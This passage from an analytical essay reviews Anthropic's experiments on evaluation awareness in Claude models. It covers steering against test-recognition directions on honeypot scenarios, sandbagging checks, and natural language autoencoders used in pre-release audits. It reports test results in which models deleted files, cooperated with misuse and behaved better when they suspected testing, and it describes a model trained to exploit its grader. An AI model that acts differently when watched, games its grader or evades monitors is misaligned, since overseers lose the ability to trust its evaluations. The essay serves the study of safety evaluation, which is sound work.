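| Honeypots (100 prompts) | 0% | 0% to 5% for most directions, 8% to 9% at most | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 0% | 0% | Not compared |

Suppressing any of the 14 directions also made the model mention tests less often on the honeypots, down from more than 80% of the time without steering.

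#### Uncertainty in the honeypot results

Anthropic notes that even the steered model's highest rate did not exceed Sonnet 4's. The captions of the steering charts mention no intervals, although a chart elsewhere in the same investigation has them. Intervals matter here because they are wide. By a rough calculation, nine misaligned responses in 100 give a 95% interval of about 5% to 16%, and 11 in 100 give 6% to 19%. If the two sets of responses are independent, the interval for the difference runs from 10 points in Sonnet 4.5's favour to 6 points against it. Sonnet 4.5 would pass a non-inferiority test only if the margin were about 5 points or more.

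The 8% to 9% figure is cautious for two reasons. It is the worst of 14 results, so chance has probably pushed it up, and Anthropic adjusted the steering strength by trial and error to get the largest effects it could without garbling the output. These choices are reasonable when looking for the worst case, but they would be a problem for someone trying to prove that an effect exists.

As a control, Anthropic steered against ten random autoencoder features. Awareness fell less than it did with the chosen directions, and the model took no misaligned actions. This is good evidence against the idea that any strong disturbance causes misbehaviour, but ten is a small sample. If the 14 chosen and ten random directions were interchangeable, the one that caused the most misbehaviour would still be a chosen one 58% of the time. A permutation test would give a p-value below 0.05 only if at least five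 of the chosen directions produced misaligned actions and none of the random ones did. Anthropic also matched the random features in size only to the chosen features, and scaled the four directions from prompt pairs separately.

#### What the steering changed

In the scenario with the compliance scan, the unsteered model refused to delete the files. With one direction suppressed, it did its routine tasks and then deleted the files without discussing whether it should. Anthropic suggests that the steering may have put the model into a mode in which it takes every obvious action, or may have weakened its reasoning. In the second case, the rise in misbehaviour would be weaker evidence about evaluation awareness.

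To check whether the same representations matter without steering, Anthropic sampled 1,000 responses from an earlier snapshot of the model, ten for each honeypot. Among responses that did not mention a test, four of the features predicted which were misaligned, but only slightly better than chance. The 1,000 responses are not independent, because each prompt produced ten of them.

A further experiment used 50 longer scenarios, with another AI model playing the users and tools. Suppressing at least two of the directions increased several kinds of concerning behaviour, and the strongest effects were well outside the range for random features. The model mostly went along with harmful instructions rather than pursuing harmful aims of its own. No setting made it score worse than Sonnet 4 or Opus 4.1.

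Anthropic concluded that the model's good behaviour depended partly on evaluation awareness, that the model still behaved at least as well as earlier models, and that developers need more realistic tests. Anthropic had set no numerical rules in advance for judging the steering results, although it had set them for deciding whether the model was "notably more capable" than its predecessors and so needed a comprehensive assessment. One criterion for that decision was a fourfold increase in effective compute.

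### Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a similar experiment with better-matched controls. All four directions and the random ones came from contrasting prompts, but the random ones used unrelated pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. This time Anthropic chose the strength by its side effects rather than by how much misbehaviour it produced, setting it at roughly the highest level that kept strange outputs negligible.

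In the automated audits, suppressing the direction that contrasts testing with ordinary conversation moderately increased misaligned behaviour. The other three directions and the random controls had much smaller effects. The chart of results includes 95% intervals. The increase was largest for cooperation with human misuse and with harmful system prompts (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model), and smaller for power-seeking and unprompted deception.

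Misbehaviour stayed near zero on other tests, which checked whether the model would sabotage research, frame someone for a crime, commit blackmail, engage in flattery or help to deceive users.

These null results are weaker because the steering didn't completely remove evaluation awareness. Anthropic checked for it by running an *activation oracle*, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, on 50 random tokens from each blackmail response. Steering almost eliminated remarks about being in a test, but the oracle still found unspoken awareness in a fairly high share of responses. The blackmail result therefore doesn't show what Opus 4.6 would do if it fully believed the scenario.

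Anthropic also looked for *sandbagging*, deliberate underperformance on tests of dangerous capabilities. Suppressing evaluation awareness or refusal didn't significantly change performance on two sets of biology questions. Anthropic describes this as no evidence of sandbagging and rightly doesn't claim that performance was equivalent.

Anthropic gives two interpretations of the increase in misuse. Opus 4.6 may help with misuse more often in real deployment than the tests suggest. Or suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case the same suspicion would protect real users too. These have opposite implications for release, and the steering experiment can't show which is correct.

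#### A changing comparison

Both cards compare the steered model with earlier models, but the result is less favourable for Opus 4.6. Steered Sonnet 4.5 did no worse than Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1. Steered Opus 4.6 did worse than unsteered Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and better only than the older Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.6 would have failed a rule requiring the steered model to do no worse than its immediate predecessor.

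That rule might be too strict, because it compares a steered model with an unsteered one. It would be fairer to steer both, and Anthropic had already run similar experiments on Opus 4.5. But choosing the comparator after seeing the results makes the test easier to pass, since some older model will usually have done worse. Anthropic writes that, of the increases in misbehaviour it found across all its tests, "none rose to levels that affected our deployment assessment", but it doesn't specify such a level in its account of the steering experiments.

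### Claude Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.2

Anthropic ran the same kind of experiment on Claude Mythos Preview. *Evaluation Awareness*, an outside summary of that part of the system card, describes a pattern similar to Opus 4.6's. Suppressing evaluation awareness increased cooperation with misuse and harmful system prompts but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation.

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported a different kind of measurement, in which an AI investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript and a judge scores the evidence for evaluation awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the evidence connects the awareness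 to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored at least 6, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

cheema objects that the card offers little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. This matters because the share of affected transcripts puts only a loose limit on the effect. Suppose the model misbehaved in 1% of audits (an invented figure), and awareness shaped its choices in 43% of them. If awareness never prevented misbehaviour, the rate without it would still be about 1%. If every one of those choices would otherwise have been harmful, the rate could be as high as 44%. The truth is probably much closer to the lower figure, but only an experiment that changes the awareness, such as steering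 or a more realistic scenario, can narrow the range.

The cut-off of 6 is better than an arbitrary number on a scale because it has a clear meaning. It determines which transcripts count as affected, but it doesn't set the share of affected transcripts that would be too high for release.

### Natural language autoencoders in audits

Steering tests a hypothesis that researchers already have, but in an audit they often don't know what to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool for such cases. Anthropic used it when auditing Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview before release.

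A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models. The first, the verbaliser $V$, turns an activation $h$ into a short text. The second, the reconstructor $R$, tries to recover the activation from the text alone. Training rewards both for making the reconstruction error small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2 \qquad\qquad \text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

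The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than guessing the average activation $\bar{h}$, and 1 if it is perfect. The autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

An explanation can have a high fraction of variance explained (FVE) and still be false. The explanations often contain false details about the input, such as naming a particular king when the text only concerns his dynasty, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as FVE rose. The researchers therefore rely on broad themes and on claims that recur across several tokens, which were both more accurate. They could measure accuracy only for claims about the input text. They had no ground truth for claims about what the model was thinking, so they looked for confirmation by other methods.

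| What the explanations suggested | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An early version of Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian because it took the user for a native Russian speaker | Inspecting the training data | Found prompts translated into English whose responses were still in the original language |
| Opus 4.6 reported 491 when a rigged tool returned 492, because it had already worked out the answer | An attribution graph, which estimates how strongly features affect an output | The model's own answer outweighed the tool's |
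| Opus 4.6 gave an even number when asked for an odd one because its instructions mentioned a reward for even numbers | Steering with an explanation edited from "reward" to "penalty" | More odd answers than with a random direction |
| Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so | Three changes meant to make it more or less suspicious | The measured awareness moved as predicted |

The first check is the most convincing because the explanations led to a specific prediction about the training data that could easily have been wrong, and the data don't depend on any method for reading activations. The attribution graph is less independent because it uses the same model's activations, though in a different way. The reward experiment is the weakest of the four because the behaviour changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it on Anthropic's public interface.

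These examples are not a random sample of the tool's hypotheses, so they don't show how often those hypotheses are correct. A tool that was right one time in ten could still provide good leads if checking them took little effort, but its unchecked output would be poor evidence for a release decision.

#### Measuring unspoken awareness

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response, generated an explanation for each token, and had another model judge whether the explanation referred to an evaluation. They flagged a response if at least one explanation did. They compared 16 evaluations with real use, steered the model towards and away from awareness of being evaluated, and rewrote test prompts to look more realistic. Measured awareness moved in the expected direction each time, although several of the changes from rewriting were within noise.

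As a baseline, the researchers applied the method to 50 real conversations with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It flagged two (4%), both about designing evaluations. The researchers treat this rate of flags in ordinary use as an approximate noise floor. Flag rates exceeded 5% in ten of the 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test.

Two in 50 gives a 95% interval of about 1% to 13%, so an evaluation only slightly above 5% may not differ from ordinary use. The rule that one explanation in 50 is enough also magnifies small errors. If the judge wrongly flagged one explanation in 1,000, and the errors were independent, it would flag

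$$1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 4.9\%$$

of responses with no real sign of awareness. The judge agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 explanations, but a check of that size can't detect an error rate of one in 1,000. The ordinary conversations are therefore a more important control than the agreement figure.

The method can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, the model openly mentioned a test in more responses than the method flagged. Yet the activation oracle in the Opus 4.6 card, also applied to 50 tokens per response, gave very high rates of unspoken awareness on the same test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a question can lead an oracle to guess a plausible answer, which might explain part of the difference. They recommend using their own measure only to compare conditions, because a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model is 20% sure it is in a test.

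Their data also favour the more worrying of the two readings of the Opus 4.6 result, in which the tests make the model look more resistant to misuse than it is. If suspicion of a test normally helped the model recognise misuse, it should be common in conversations that Anthropic had flagged as harmful or as attempts to bypass safeguards. The real conversations included some of these, yet measured awareness was low in real use. This evidence is only suggestive, because the measure misses some awareness.

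### Reliability and practical tasks

Developers increasingly need such tools. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

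A monitor that is inadequate by itself can still be useful alongside another. Suppose a monitor that reads a model's text misses 10 of every 100 harmful actions, and a second monitor that reads the model's activations catches half of those 10. Together they miss only 5. The relevant effect size for the second monitor is the number of harmful actions it catches that the first one misses, which depends on how much their misses overlap.

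Google DeepMind's interpretability team argues for judging the whole field in a similar way. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues explain why the team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. The team now picks problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures progress on *proxy tasks*, which stand in for those problems and can be tested on today's models. Their motivating example is Anthropic's steering of Sonnet 4.5, which used fairly simple methods to show that suppressing the model's representation of tests changed its behaviour, without needing a full account of how the model represents them.

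Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a test of this kind by asking AI agents to find out what was wrong with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could find the root cause without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. Two of the researchers adjusted the grading rubric on 22 reports until it matched their judgement, then froze it before grading all the runs.

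A result like this is easier to use in a decision than a faithfulness score, because finding hidden misbehaviour is close to what an auditor needs to do. But the autoencoder gave no advantage when agents could search only the pretraining data, which contained documents describing the errors. They did well without it. A deliberately planted fault may also be easier or harder to find than one that arises by accident. Someone still has to decide what success rate would justify relying on the tool.

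### Judgement with and without a stated bar

One defence of Anthropic's approach is that several kinds of evidence can together support a judgement without a numerical threshold. In the case of the Russian responses, nobody could have set a threshold for a fault that nobody expected, and the sensible response was clear once the researchers had found the faulty data. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic weighed its steering results alongside behavioural tests, outside testing and reports from early use, and said its favourable conclusion rested on the "preponderance of the evidence".

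Numerical thresholds can also fail even when they exist. Anthropic had set benchmark thresholds for ruling out that a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, but Opus 4.6 roughly reached them. Anthropic then relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought the model could do that job with existing or near-term tools, though some thought it could with sufficiently powerful ones. The thresholds were proxies for an ability that is hard to measure, so reaching them did not prove that the model had it.

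The opposing view is that without a threshold, a developer can call any result acceptable. Words such as "modest" and "moderate" don't specify an effect size, and a company about to release a model has a strong incentive to interpret them generously. Although Anthropic did not treat the benchmark thresholds as final, they were useful because outsiders could see that the model had reached them and that the decision now rested on opinion. The steering results have no threshold, so outsiders cannot tell from them when this happens.

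Evaluation results sometimes make Anthropic's judgements less favourable. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. But it didn't attach probabilities to the two labels, so a reader can't tell how much the assessed risk rose or how much further it could rise before Anthropic would withhold a model.

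The case for a stated threshold is much stronger for the steering experiments than for open-ended auditing. Before testing Opus 4.6, Anthropic had run similar experiments on at least two earlier models, so it knew what it would measure. It could have specified in advance the directions, the steering strength, the scenarios, an equally steered comparison model, and the increase that would delay release. Suppose it had required strong evidence that, with awareness suppressed, fewer than 5% of honeypot responses were misaligned. If the true rate were 2%, about 250 independent prompts would give an 80% chance of passing a one-sided test at the 5% level. That is more than the 100 in the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, but reasonable for a company that can generate scenarios automatically.

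For open-ended auditing, researchers can instead state what would refute each hypothesis before checking it. For example, the proposed cause of the Russian responses would have lost most of its support if the training data had contained no mismatched translations.
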